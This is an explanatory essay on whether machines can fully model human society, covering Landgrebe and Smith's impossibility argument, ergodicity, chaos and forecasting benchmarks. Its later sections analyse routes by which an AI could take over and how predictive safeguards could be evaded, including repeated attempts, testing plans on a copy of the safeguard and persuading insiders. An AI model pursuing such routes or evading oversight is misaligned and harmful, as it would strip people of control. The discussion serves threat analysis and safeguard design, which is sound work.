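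Causal forecasts are hard to check because nobody can rerun the same year with a different decision. The Forecasting Research Institute plans to test them in Freeciv, a computer game about building a civilisation. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision, and play on from there many times. This would at least show how much worse AI systems are at causal questions than at ordinary ones. The gap could be larger in real life, where people may learn of a decision in advance and react to it.

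A simpler problem with long-range forecasts is that they take years to check. ForecastBench has included a question on whether a person will set foot on Mars by 2030, but it can't score the answers until the question resolves. By the time anyone can check a ten-year forecast, the model that made it will be obsolete. Success at three-month forecasts is weak evidence of success at ten-year ones, because the rule that the world changes slowly becomes less reliable over longer periods. An AI choosing where to build a power station or whether to start a war would depend on these untested long-range forecasts.

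AI progress has been unusually hard to forecast. Alexander writes that in summer 2026 top human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a famous set of mathematical puzzles, that year. AI solved one within months, which gives that forecast a Brier score of 0.90. Alexander says that forecasters have underestimated AI every year, which makes bad luck a less likely explanation for this miss. Their usual methods may work badly whenever the past is a poor guide.

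Forecasting scores also barely measure how well someone predicts rare disasters. If an event has a 1% chance and a forecaster says 0.01%, the expected Brier score gets worse by only about 0.0001. The gap between Cassi's system and the superforecasters on ForecastBench's market questions is nearly fifty times larger, and even that is too small to show which is better. Yet the same error would lead someone deciding whether to take a risk that could kill a million people to expect 100 deaths instead of 10,000.

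## Is a complete model of human affairs impossible for a machine?

A complete model of human affairs would predict the consequences of any action precisely enough to act on. The failed predictions described so far don't prove that a machine could never have such a model, since a better machine with more data might succeed. Jobst Landgrebe, who founded an AI company, and the philosopher Barry Smith think, for mathematical reasons, that no machine ever will.

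In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022), Landgrebe and Smith argue mainly against *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), an AI that copes with the problems of the human world at least as well as people do. They call human societies "complex systems of complex systems", so their argument covers models of society as well as of the mind. The second edition (2025) keeps the core argument. In *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), Landgrebe and Smith restate it in statistical terms and reply to objections.

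### The argument in steps

Put together, the book and the paper argue roughly as follows.

1. An AGI would need an intelligence at least comparable to that of human beings.
2. The only way to engineer one is to write software that emulates the human brain and nervous system.
3. To emulate a system's behaviour, engineers need a mathematical model that predicts it.
4. The brain is a *complex system*. It evolves, it constantly exchanges energy with its surroundings, its behaviour depends on context, and there is no fixed set of states that it can be in.
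5. Complex systems are non-ergodic (a term explained below), so the data they produce in future will not follow the same distribution as the data they produced in the past.
6. Machine learning is reliable only if the two distributions are the same.
7. Therefore, nobody can obtain the model, either by deriving it or by learning it from data, and AGI is impossible.

Landgrebe and Smith hold that everything obeys the laws of physics, so they accept that physics determines what people do. Their argument does not depend on a soul or on gaps in those laws. They also say that faster computers would make no difference.

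Landgrebe and Smith claim that AGI is impossible in the same strong sense as a program that solves Turing's halting problem, which no programmer could write, however clever. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, objects that they offer no proof like Turing's. Turing assumed that such a program existed and derived a contradiction, whereas Landgrebe and Smith argue that each existing method of modelling complex systems fails. They add that a successful method would have to be a greater advance than the invention of calculus, and that the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg thought it would never come. Rapaport replies that this shows, at most, that no such method is known now.

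He is right about the book. The paper relies more on the step from non-ergodicity to unreliable learning, which is precise enough to test.

### A gamble that grows on average and ruins most players

Landgrebe and Smith explain non-ergodicity with a gamble from the physicist Ole Peters. In each round, a player's money is multiplied by either 1.5 or 0.6, depending on a fair coin toss. A player who starts with $100 has four equally likely results after two rounds.

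| Tosses | Money |
|---|---|
| Win, win | $225 |
| Win, lose | $90 |
| Lose, win | $90 |
| Lose, lose | $36 |

The average is $110.25, which is growth of 5% a round, yet three of the four results are losses.

Over many rounds, a player wins about as often as they lose. Their money therefore changes by a typical factor of

√(1.5 × 0.6) = √0.9 ≈ 0.949

a round, a loss of about 5%. After 100 rounds the average over all possible results is about $13,000, but the typical player has 52 cents, and only about 14% of players are ahead. As *Cooperation in a non-Ergodic World on a Network* (2024) explains, a few players become enormously rich and pull up the average, while almost everyone else has next to nothing.

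A process is *ergodic* if the average over all possible histories equals the average over time in a single history, which is essentially the definition in *The time interpretation of expected utility theory* (2018). The player's wealth is non-ergodic because one average shows growth and the other shows decline.

The answer can depend on what one measures. Peters and Gell-Mann (2014), in *Evaluating gambles using dynamics*, point out that when wealth multiplies like this, the average change in its logarithm is the same for one player over a long time as for many players in a single round. Each round adds either ln 1.5 ≈ 0.405 or ln 0.6 ≈ −0.511 to the logarithm, so the average change is −0.053 in both cases. Someone who picks the right quantity, here the logarithm of wealth, can therefore work out from the odds how a player will fare in the long run.

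### Does non-ergodicity make the future unlike the past?

*Distribution shift* is a difference between a model's training data and the data it processes in use. It can make a model that did very well in training perform badly afterwards. Landgrebe and Smith claim that non-ergodic processes produce such a shift, and that human intelligence and its surroundings always produce one.

Their own gamble is a counterexample. Wealth in it is non-ergodic, but the chance of winning a round is always one half. A program given the results of 1,000 rounds would typically estimate this chance to within about 1.6 percentage points, and its estimate would be just as accurate for the millionth round.

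Landgrebe and Smith's formal definition makes the problem worse. It covers only systems whose overall probability distribution stays the same over time, though such systems can still be non-ergodic. As Shalizi and Kontorovich explain in *Predictive PAC Learning and Process Decompositions* (2013), a non-ergodic system of this kind is a mixture of ergodic ones, one of which is selected at random at the start. In their simplest example, a sequence is either all zeros or all ones, with equal probability. The average over both possibilities is one half, while the average within each sequence is zero or one. But anyone who sees the first digit can predict all the others.

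Shalizi and Kontorovich conclude that a learner's performance matters in the history it is actually in, not on average over histories that never happened. A program trained on the zeros would predict them perfectly but fail on the ones, much as a model of one country's voters may fail in another country. Ergodicity isn't enough to make learning practical, because an ergodic process can take arbitrarily long to settle to its averages. A society could be ergodic and still never repeat itself within any record that people could keep.

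Landgrebe and Smith anticipate part of this objection, saying that the gamble "does not generalise to real complex systems", which lack its recurrent patterns. A gambler's wealth is always a positive number, while a society can enter kinds of state that nobody had thought of. A model of rumours built in 1980, for example, would have had no variable for social media. This is a fair description of societies, but it means their argument depends on novelty and hardly at all on ergodicity.

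A machine-learning model can sometimes handle new kinds of cases, because they may follow the same rules as the cases it was trained on. For example, weather models can forecast record heat in one place after learning from data on hotter places. Landgrebe and Smith show that success in training gives "no guarantee as to future performance" when the data change, but they then argue as if failure were certain.

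In *Learning Whenever Learning is Possible*, Hanneke (2017) asks what a program can learn if the cases it is given may change over time in any way. He compares three kinds of learner.

- An *inductive* learner fixes its rule for making predictions at the end of training.
- A *self-adaptive* learner keeps adjusting its rule as new cases arrive, although nobody tells it the right answers.
- An *online* learner also finds out the right answer after each prediction, as an election forecaster does.

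Hanneke constructs a self-adaptive learner that succeeds in the long run whenever any self-adaptive learner could. He proves that no inductive learner can match this, so a program that keeps learning has an advantage over one that stops. Online learners can succeed in some situations where both self-adaptive and inductive learners must fail.

These theorems count against the idea that changing data rule out learning. They offer less support for modelling a society, because they assume that the right answer for a given case never changes. Depositors may ignore a rumour one year and panic at the same rumour the next. Hanneke also argues that no statistical test can reliably determine whether a process allows this kind of learning. Past data therefore can't settle Landgrebe and Smith's dispute with their opponents.

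### Building something without a model of it

Landgrebe and Smith also assume that engineers need a predictive model of human intelligence before they can build a machine that equals it. Rapaport quotes a reply by the computer scientist Edward Fredkin: "We still don't understand feathers, but we can fly." Rapaport says most AI researchers want a program to get the results that a brain gets, and don't mind whether it gets them in the same way. Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* (2023) adds that people regularly build complex systems they don't understand. *Considering Counterarguments on the Singularity* gives the internet and the global economy as examples. Natural selection produced human brains without using a model at all.

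One reader of that post replied that this misses Landgrebe and Smith's real claim, which is that training data must be as varied as the situations a machine will face, and that no collection of human behaviour is varied enough. This argument is better than the one about understanding, and it could explain why simulated people do poorly on new questions. But it assumes that a machine can handle only the kinds of situation its training data contain.

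The book itself describes an exception. DeepMind's program AlphaGo, which beat the best human players at the board game Go, produced strategies that were not in the examples its engineers gave it. Landgrebe and Smith accept this, but they say the method works only in confined settings with complete rules.

### Problems that nobody had solved

In their 2026 paper, Landgrebe and Smith predict that tests with fresh material will show that machines can't cope with sequences of symbols absent from their training data.

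They dismiss much of the existing evidence because of *contamination*, which happens when test answers leak into the training data. Their main example is SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks whose results OpenAI stopped reporting in February 2026. Models from several companies could reproduce some of the official solutions from memory. OpenAI also examined 138 tasks that a strong model had often failed and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. However, some of the flawed tests had rejected correct programs, which makes a model look worse than it is.

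An unsolved mathematical problem avoids contamination because there is no answer to leak. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, published in September 2026, showed that a smooth flow under a suitable external force can develop a singularity. That autumn, OpenAI also settled a decades-old question by proving that quantum Yang–Mills theory exists.

*Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier and simpler case. A system called FunSearch looked for large *cap sets*. In eight dimensions, a cap set is a set of points whose eight coordinates are each 0, 1 or 2, with no three points in a line (lines may wrap round from 2 to 0). A language model wrote short programs that built such sets, another program checked and scored the results, and the language model then tried to improve the best programs. FunSearch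 found a cap set of 512 points, while the largest previously known had 496.

Nobody had these results before the machines produced them, so they can't have been in the training data, and Landgrebe and Smith's prediction is false as written. Landgrebe and Smith could still make the argument they made about Go, because mathematics also has fixed rules. A program can check a formal proof, so a machine can try many ideas and keep the ones that work, but nobody can check a plan for stopping a bank run this way. The forecasting results are more relevant to human affairs. The best AI systems roughly match the best human forecasters on new public events, though those results cover only a few months ahead.

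### What a computer could do with the right numbers

Some critics of Landgrebe and Smith argue from physics that a computer must be able to do whatever a brain does. The *Church–Turing thesis* holds that a Turing machine, a very simple idealised computer, can compute anything that a person could work out by following a mechanical procedure. In 1985 the physicist David Deutsch proposed a stronger, physical version, now known as the *Church–Turing–Deutsch principle*, which holds that a universal computer can perfectly simulate any finite physical system. Deutsch showed that an ordinary computer can't perfectly simulate quantum systems, so he described a quantum computer that could.

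If a brain were isolated from its surroundings, its quantum state would change over a time t according to the operator

U(t) = e^(−iHt/ħ),

where H is the Hamiltonian, as in chemistry, and ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π. By Deutsch's principle, a large enough quantum computer could carry out this calculation.

Landgrebe and Smith answer that the principle is a conjecture, and that using it would require the Hamiltonian and starting state of about 10²⁶ particles and of everything around them. The lack of data is the more serious difficulty. Storing one byte per particle would take 100 trillion terabytes, and storing a full quantum state would take vastly more. Nobody could measure that state in a living person anyway.

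They also say that a perfect simulation would follow only one possible history and so would not solve the forecasting problem. This is less convincing, because someone with such a simulator could run it many times from slightly different starting states, as weather centres do, and count how often each result occurred.

Deutsch's principle also weakens their comparison with the halting problem. No program can solve the halting problem, but if Deutsch is right, a program that behaves like a human brain does exist, and the difficulty is finding it.

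*Universal approximation* theorems seem to offer similar hope for learning. A neural network with one hidden layer computes

g(x) = C·σ(Ax + b),

where x is the input, A, b and C contain adjustable numbers, and σ is a fixed function that the network applies to each entry of Ax + b. With σ(z) = max(0, z), for example, two hidden units are enough to reproduce the absolute value of x exactly, as σ(x) + σ(−x). George Cybenko, and separately Kurt Hornik and colleagues, proved in 1989 that large enough networks of this kind can come as close as anyone likes to any continuous function on a bounded range. Later mathematicians showed that this works for any continuous σ that isn't a polynomial.

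Landgrebe and Smith correctly point out that the theorem guarantees only that suitable numbers exist, not that training will find them. The theorem also requires a fixed function and a limited range of inputs. Countless networks would fit fifty timings of a gently swinging pendulum but predict different timings for wider swings, and the theorem gives no reason to prefer any of them. Like Deutsch's principle, it concerns what a machine could do if someone supplied the right numbers. For human affairs, those numbers still have to come from observing people.

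### Chaos in the brain

In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, written for the research group AI Impacts, Heninger and Johnson (2023) make the more modest claim that chaos may leave some human behaviour unpredictable to any intelligence. Heisenberg's uncertainty principle means there is always some error at the scale of atoms, and chaos could magnify it.

Individual neurons and small neural networks can behave chaotically, although they often don't. Nobody knows whether the brain as a whole magnifies atomic disturbances until they change a decision, or whether a more stable intermediate process stops them from growing. Heninger and Johnson think chaos probably makes some important aspects of behaviour unpredictable, but they don't claim to have proved it.

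Forecasters can often still predict the averages of a chaotic system. Heninger and Johnson warn that this fails if the averages themselves drift unpredictably, or if the system can settle into different patterns depending on how it started. Chaos of this kind could also make a brain much harder to simulate. A few variables may not be enough to represent each neuron, so the simulation might have to track the neuron's proteins, or even its atoms.

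Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, replied in the online discussion of *superintelligence is not omniscience* that chaos in the brain is a poor reason to expect AGI to be difficult. Human brains do very improbable things, such as getting people to the Moon, and there must be some systematic reason they can. Byrnes argues that a program could work on the same principles. Chaos can't be that reason, because its only predictable benefits are those of a random number generator, which a programmer can easily add.

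Byrnes accepts that chaos could prevent anyone from forecasting a person's exact thoughts days ahead, but he thinks it would be "crazy" to expect such a forecast anyway. He adds that a sensible AI would make plans that don't rely on predicting unpredictable things. Another commenter compared this to pinball, where experts try to keep the ball where they can control it and avoid the parts of the table where its path is chaotic.

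This seems a good answer on whether people can build an AGI. The limit on forecasting remains, though, and planners can't always avoid unpredictable people. For example, a central bank may have to choose an interest rate before it knows what one finance minister will decide.

### Questions a machine can't answer about itself

A complete model is impossible in at least one strict sense, even with perfect data and no chaos. David Wolpert, a physicist and computer scientist, proved this in *Physical Limits of Inference* (2008). He considered any device that can be set up with a yes-or-no question about the universe and then gives an answer. Because the device is part of the universe, some of those questions are about the device.

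Suppose someone asks a machine that can only answer yes or no, "Will your answer to this question be no?" If it answers yes, it is wrong because it didn't answer no, and if it answers no, it is wrong because it did. Extra intelligence or information wouldn't help, so every such machine has at least one question it can't answer correctly.

Two devices also can't both predict each other perfectly if people can choose each device's question independently. Suppose someone asks device A whether B will answer yes, and asks B whether A will answer no. A is right only if their answers match, and B is right only if they differ, so one of them must be wrong.

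Popper claimed that no predictor can predict its own future results, and Wolpert's theorem is a precise version of a related claim. It applies to human affairs because a machine that gives influential advice is part of the society it predicts, and so are its rivals' machines. But the theorem guarantees only that there are some questions such a machine can't answer. It doesn't limit how well a machine could forecast a wheat harvest, or an election if it kept the forecast secret.

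### Incomplete models that work

In *Reality cannot be turned into mathematics*, Landgrebe and Smith say that people can make predictive models of "only small portions of reality", and they recommend heuristics, which let people intervene in a system without describing it fully. They define intelligence as the ability to respond well to new situations without preparation, and they believe that human beings have it. People manage this without a complete model of society, so the lack of one can't be enough to stop a machine from doing the same.

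According to Shalizi and Kontorovich, the mathematician Norbert Wiener had similarly argued that weather forecasters don't need a full model of the atmosphere's dynamics and that having one wouldn't help them.

Whether driverless cars are reliable enough depends on the standard used. Landgrebe and Smith demand the reliability of a mathematical proof, which they say nobody can achieve in real traffic. Rapaport answers that human drivers don't meet this standard either. He would compare the total number of serious accidents that driverless cars and human drivers have, even if the cars had some kinds of accident that people never have.

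Rapaport asks how small the gap between a partial model and the world must be before a machine can operate successfully. He doesn't give a figure, and there probably isn't one that fits every case. For example, a driverless car can brake when it doesn't recognise something in the road, but a government that has just announced a new currency can't wait until it understands how people are reacting.

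## What does the difficulty imply for AI takeover and for safeguards?

An *AI takeover* would be an event in which one or more AI systems gained control of human society against people's wishes. Some researchers who doubt that this could happen rely partly on how hard people are to predict. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. To gain power over people, an AI would have to choose actions that make them cooperate or stop them resisting.
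2. Choosing those actions requires a good model of how people and institutions respond.
3. Nobody can derive such a model from physics, and learned models are unreliable in new situations.
4. An AI could therefore be much more intelligent than people without being much more powerful.

The same difficulty affects people who want to prevent a takeover. Some of the most ambitious proposals for safe AI would block harmful actions by predicting their consequences, which also requires a model of society.

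### The genius in the Neolithic village

Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, argued in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Ernie Davis* (2019) that intelligence doesn't bring unlimited power. He complained that Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom think "if you're smart enough you get to be God". He said that if a genius from 2019 arrived in a Neolithic village, the villagers could still kill him. Davis thought there was less than a 1% chance that autonomous AI would be one of humanity's major problems within 200 years. He was much more worried about people misusing AI.

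His estimate had other grounds too. He thought engineers could easily build an AI that people can switch off, and he would have been surprised to see human-level AI within 50 years. He said that startling progress in machine understanding would shorten that timeline and make the problem harder. He would be impressed by a program that could watch a film and answer questions about it. AI systems can now do this, which removes some of the support for his estimate but doesn't weaken the village example.

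Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, had already answered a similar argument by Davis in 2015. He wrote that someone sent back a thousand years with all the modern knowledge and technology they wanted could conceivably become dominant in wealth and power. Davis's genius differs mainly in bringing no tools, and arrives as a stranger. AI systems are in a different position, because people connect them to their computers and ask them for advice.

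Resources matter whether or not an AI can predict people. Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing* points out that Enrico Fermi and Alan Turing helped the Allies win the Second World War, but neither gained significant political power. Their ideas were useful only because governments could enrich uranium and intercept messages. A rogue AI would start with far fewer resources than governments and large companies.

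### How a testable version has fared

Narayanan and Kapoor turned the doubt into a testable prediction. In a September 2025 guide on their site AI as Normal Technology, they restated their view that AI can far outperform people at chess but at relatively few real-world tasks. They expected trained people to remain competitive with AI at forecasting geopolitical events and at persuading people to act against their own interests.

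Narayanan and Kapoor think good human forecasters are already close to the irreducible error, the part that no forecaster can remove with the available information. This limit can change. For example, better polls make elections easier to forecast. Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI with trained teams that have simple automated tools, not with unaided individuals, because people can use AI too.

The forecasting half of the prediction has held so far, since the best AI systems have caught up with the best human forecasters but are not clearly ahead. Good Judgment points out that forecasters can answer some of ForecastBench's supposed real-world questions from sports or climate records, such as whether Messi would outscore Ronaldo at the World Cup. Those questions are a poor test of judgement about new geopolitical situations. But AI reached parity little more than a year after the prediction,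 and nobody knows yet whether it will surpass the best human forecasters.

Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* roughly estimates how much better than prediction markets an AI forecaster could be. If a market gives a 50% chance to something that will in fact happen, the best possible AI forecaster would on average give it between 54% and 62%. The estimate is based on analogies with earlier advances, including the lead of chess programs over grandmasters. Daniel Reeves's 2010 study had found that prediction markets beat simple statistical models by only 3% for American football and 6% for film revenues. Alexander, who wrote the post, replies to Reeves that sports leagues deliberately keep their matches even, so world events should leave more room for skill.

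There is some evidence against the persuasion half. In 2025 Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues had people and a language model try to talk quiz-takers into particular answers. The model was more persuasive, even when the answers were wrong and cost the quiz-takers money. The stakes were small and the human persuaders weren't trained professionals, so the prediction could still be right.

### How much advantage does an attacker need?

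Even if both predictions hold, an AI may not need to be far better than people to take over. It needs enough of an advantage over its opponents, and any limit on prediction applies to them too. Sotala, in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, accepts that looking further ahead can require exponentially more measurements, but argues that this doesn't mean humans are near the limit.

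Sotala reproduces the psychologist James Shanteau's list of professions in which experts perform well or badly. Weather forecasters and chess masters perform well, while intelligence analysts, stock brokers and parole officers perform badly. Weather forecasters face the same task every day and soon learn whether they were right, while the professions that perform badly get much less useful feedback. A machine might have the most room to improve on people in those professions, but it would face the same shortage of feedback.

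The value of a small advantage depends on whether the AI can afford to lose. Suppose it has a 54% chance of winning each of many independent contests, such as bids for contracts. It will win most of 101 contests about 79% of the time, and most of 1,001 contests more than 99% of the time. But if people shut it down after its first defeat, its chance of winning ten contests in a row is

0.54¹⁰ ≈ 0.002,

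or about one in 500. A slight superiority in prediction is therefore a much better basis for slowly getting rich than for an open revolt.

Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares expect a much larger advantage. In *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they compare a superintelligence to the chess program Stockfish 17. Human opponents can't predict its moves, but they can easily predict that it will win. Yudkowsky and Soares think that as an AI gets smarter, its success becomes easier to predict even though its individual actions become harder to predict.

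The example shows that a winner doesn't need to have planned the whole game in advance, but not that human affairs are enough like chess for the smarter side to win. Understanding AI's reviewer notes that chess players see the whole board, know all the rules and start with equal forces, none of which is true of a war. He adds that a person can match a chess program by running a second copy and playing its moves. By the same reasoning, a rogue AI would have to outwit people advised by the second-best AI. This is a good reply if several companies have similar systems and some reliably take people's side, but it fails if one system is far ahead or if all of them have the same fault.

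The reviewer also finds a tension in the book. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that nobody, however clever, can predict the results of evolution or AI training in detail. If so, he says, living things and societies may also be too complex for a superintelligence to control. This argument works against plans that depend on detailed foresight, but an AI could choose plans that don't.

### Steering without foresight

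An actor who can correct course needs much less foresight. If errors in a forecast double every day, they are 1,024 times as large after ten days, but someone who measures the situation and adjusts each morning only has to cope with one day's growth. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) gives the example of weather control. Nobody can predict the weather more than about ten days ahead, but people can partly control it, for instance by seeding clouds, if they keep adjusting.

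The same list gives three reasons why chaos limits an AI less than one might think. First, it is hard to prove that a system with many variables is chaotic. Second, engineers can sometimes remove the chaos or make it irrelevant to their purposes. Third, it is sometimes possible to control which of several chaotic patterns a system follows.

AI Impacts cites the political scientist James C. Scott, who observed that planned forests, farms and cities tend to be simpler than unplanned ones. Governments have often made people easier to predict by giving them fixed surnames, addresses and standard forms to fill in. An AI that already had some power could also use it to make a society easier to understand. This weakens the argument that the difficulty of modelling society protects against AI takeover, because that argument assumes an AI must understand a society before it can gain power over it.

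Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman, two computer scientists, have argued that intelligence matters less over long periods. Their evidence, as AI Impacts describes it, is that Swedish doctors, lawyers and economists have higher cognitive scores than mayors, members of parliament and chief executives, whose work involves longer-term goals. Barak and Edelman conclude that people with specialised AI tools could compete with a superintelligent AI. AI Impacts doubts this, because people are bad at many things that aren't inherently unpredictable, and because intelligence gives some advantage even when there is chaos. It adds that a trade-off between intelligence and other skills useful to leaders, such as charisma, would also explain the Swedish data. Those data cover only the range of human intelligence, so they are weak evidence about anything far outside it.

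### Which routes to power depend on a model of society?

AI Impacts describes a type of story told in discussions of superintelligence. A confined AI says something that makes its listener use a slightly different tone of voice with the next person they meet, which starts a chain of events that ends with factories capable of killing everyone. Chaos makes this plan ridiculous, because a small error at any step would ruin the rest. Other routes to takeover depend much less on precise prediction.

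| Route to power | What the AI would have to predict about people |
|---|---|
| Steering society through a long chain of subtle actions | Nearly everything, at every link |
| Swinging an election | Average reactions, including how people would react if they found out |
| Persuading someone with useful access | How at least one of many candidates will respond |
| Doing useful work until people hand over control | Mainly what its users want in the near future |
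| Breaking into computers | Very little |
| Releasing an engineered disease | Little about society, but a lot about biology |

The long chain is probably impossible. An election is hard to predict for the same reasons that polling is difficult, although an AI might improve its chances of getting the result it wants. Persuading one person is easier because the AI could approach many people and learn from each refusal. If one employee in 200 would copy a file for a stranger, the AI doesn't need to know in advance which one, as long as the others don't report it.

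AI Impacts thinks there may be a fairly low limit on how far any particular person can be persuaded. An AI could try to manipulate someone by simulating their brain and testing thousands of messages on the simulation, but this won't work if chaos makes an accurate simulation impossible. However, salespeople persuade customers without simulating their brains, so an AI may not need to either.

Attacks on computers require little understanding of society. A program usually does the same thing given the same input, and an attacker can often obtain a copy and practise on it. An engineered disease would spread whether or not its maker understood the people it infected. The obstacle is biology, and Understanding AI's reviewer argues that even a superintelligence would need slow experiments to learn whether a design worked.

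Holden Karnofsky's *AI could defeat all of us combined*, published on Cold Takes, is about this more direct kind of conflict rather than subtle manipulation. It argues that whoever trained the first human-level AI could use the same computers to run several hundred million copies of it for about a year. If so, the AI would be more like a large country's workforce than like one genius in a village. It would still need hardware, electricity and some way to act in the physical world.

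Keeping power would require a better model of people than destroying things would. As long as an AI needed humans to repair power stations and make chips, it would have to keep millions of them cooperating and would face all the difficulties of governing. An AI with enough robots to do this work wouldn't have this problem. The limits of prediction are therefore more reassuring if an AI needs a working human society than if it doesn't.

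Even if Landgrebe and Smith are right that no machine can have a complete model of human affairs, an attacker wouldn't need one to take several of these routes. The attack might still fail. According to Lawfare, Yudkowsky and Soares leave three questions open, including whether a misaligned AI (one with goals its makers didn't intend) could overthrow humanity.

### Safeguards that predict consequences

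The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a *Scientist AI* in 2025, and Bengio founded a non-profit organisation, LawZero, to develop it. A Scientist AI wouldn't pursue goals in the world. It would form theories from evidence and answer questions, using two main parts:

- a *world model*, which holds many rival theories and gives each a probability
- an *inference machine*, which uses those theories to calculate the probability of an answer.

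People could use the Scientist AI as a guardrail for other AI systems. Before an AI agent acted, the Scientist AI would estimate the probability that the action would cause serious harm, and software would block the action if the estimate exceeded a set limit.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and others, including Bengio, 2024) proposes something stronger. The approach combines a mathematical world model, a *safety specification* that defines which effects are acceptable, and a *verifier* that produces a checkable proof that the AI meets the specification. The proof might guarantee, for example, that the probability of a certain harm stays below one in a million, but the guarantee holds only if the world model is right.

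Dalrymple also set up Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at ARIA, a British government research agency, to develop tools for this approach. The programme aimed first at uses such as balancing electricity grids, for which engineers already have good models. Researchers have not produced such a guarantee for a general-purpose AI that deals with the public. The proofs look more feasible than they did in 2024, since AI systems have written long machine-checked proofs about quantum field theory. But as with the Yang–Mills proof, people would still have to decide whether the theorem means what they think it means, which would be much harder for a theorem about a society's safety.

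Part of the difficulty is turning a rule such as "Don't undermine elections" into a definition that uses the variables in a program's model. People can undermine an election by bribing officials, spreading a rumour or closing polling stations, and these acts have as little in common physically as Fodor's payments by cheque and by wampum. A list of known methods would leave out any that nobody has thought of yet.

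### Worden on models of the social world

The world model is the larger problem. Worden (2026), in *AI and World Models*, argues that a guardrail has to cover the social world as well as the physical one, because AI can do unforeseen harm in both. He describes three differences between physical and social theories.

- Scientists can say fairly precisely where a physical theory applies. Newton's mechanics, for instance, works at speeds far below that of light. Social theories have fuzzy boundaries.
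- A good physical theory explains a large amount of data with a few assumptions. Social theories rarely state their assumptions so concisely, and researchers rarely compare them systematically with large amounts of data.
- Physical theories usually predict what will happen and how uncertain the prediction is. Even a good theory of human behaviour would probably imply that people are unpredictable.

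The third contrast is too strong, since social scientists can predict many averages and estimate their own errors. The first is the most serious for a safeguard, because an engineer can refuse to use a formula outside its known range, but nobody knows exactly where a model of bank runs stops working.

Worden nevertheless thinks a cautious system could make use of vague social theories. Suppose an AI proposes that a bank announce the sale of one of its divisions, and the safeguard blocks anything with more than a 1% chance of causing a run. One theory, with a probability of 90%, gives a 0.1% chance of a run. Another, with a probability of 10%, gives a 20% chance. The overall chance is

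0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.0209,

or about 2%, so the safeguard blocks the announcement. A system that used only the more probable theory would have allowed it. Broad uncertainty leads to caution here because the safeguard counts the less likely theory as well. Worden's rule for such a system is "If you don't understand it, don't let it happen".

He also insists that engineers must build the world model from conventional software, because nobody has a usable theory of what a large neural network will do. He compares such a network to a multiplication program that looks up its answers in a huge table of unknown origin. If the program passes 120 tests, he says, we know only that it works in those 120 cases.

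Worden's argument underrates testing. If a system passes 3,000 randomly chosen tests without a failure, we can be 95% confident that it fails in less than about 0.1% of cases of the same kind, even if we don't know how it works. But his worry is justified when the kind of case changes, or when an opponent looks for cases where the system fails. The drawback of his solution is that a hand-written model of society, though easier to reason about, would probably predict much less well than neural networks, which produce the best available forecasts of human events.

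Engineers could avoid some of this by checking a tool before anyone uses it. Worden suggests an "Engineer AI" that only designs devices such as computer programs, and supplies each with a theory of how it works and a proof that ordinary software can check. Proving that a program calculates the area of a circle correctly requires no knowledge of people, but some is needed to prove that a program for approving loans will do no harm. Worden accepts that his Engineer AI would still need a world model.

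### One gap is enough

A safeguard has to deal with every harmful plan, while an attacker needs only one that works. Suppose a safeguard recognises 99% of harmful plans, and an AI can think of 100 plans whose chances of getting through are independent. The chance that at least one would get through is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

The 63% chance of success applies if the AI can keep trying, or if it can first test its plans on a copy of the safeguard. If it can't tell which plan the safeguard will miss, and people shut it down after one blocked attempt, its chance is only 1%. Keeping the safeguard's details secret and treating every blocked attack as an emergency may therefore help as much as a better world model.

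An attacker that survives a failed attempt can use it to improve the next plan. The people who run a safeguard can learn from the attacks it blocks, but they don't discover an attack it missed until the harm becomes visible, which may be too late.

A safeguard has one advantage over an attacker, because it can block any action whose effects are unclear without knowing what those effects would be, while the attacker has to find an action that will work. The safeguard could permit only a short list of well-understood tasks. It would then need a reliable way to recognise the cases its model covers, but not a complete model of human affairs.

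It is hard to estimate a model's uncertainty when something new happens. A rumour model from 1980 might make a precise but wrong prediction about a rumour on social media, with little uncertainty attached, because it assumes that rumours spread by telephone. Averaging over many theories doesn't help if they all leave out the same thing.

Refusing actions can also cause problems. If an AI proposes a million actions, of which 100 are harmful, and the safeguard blocks 99 of the harmful ones and 5% of the rest, it will wrongly block about 50,000 harmless actions. Only about one refusal in 500 will be justified. Users may start to override the safeguard, or switch to a competitor's AI with a looser one. Some refusals are themselves dangerous. Davis said that people could easily switch off a well-designed AI, except one that controls a power grid that can't work without it.

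Other safeguards depend less on predicting consequences. A company can keep an AI off the internet, limit how much money it can spend, require two people to approve certain actions, and keep the power grid able to run without it. These measures restrict what an AI can do even if nobody has foreseen how it might misuse its abilities. However, people can still approve a harmful plan that looks harmless, and every restriction makes the AI less useful.

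Narayanan and Kapoor recommend a similar approach for society as a whole. They call it *resilience*, which means preparing to respond quickly to harms that nobody foresaw. They observe on AI as Normal Technology that people have predicted AI's abilities better than its social effects. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, published a five-year forecast that proved remarkably accurate about the technology but, as he has conceded, much less accurate about its effects on society. Most observers were also surprised when some chatbot users developed delusions, and the election manipulation that many had expected had not happened by the time Narayanan and Kapoor wrote. Resilience works best against harms that build up slowly enough for people to notice and respond, and offers much less protection against a fast attack that leaves nobody able to respond.
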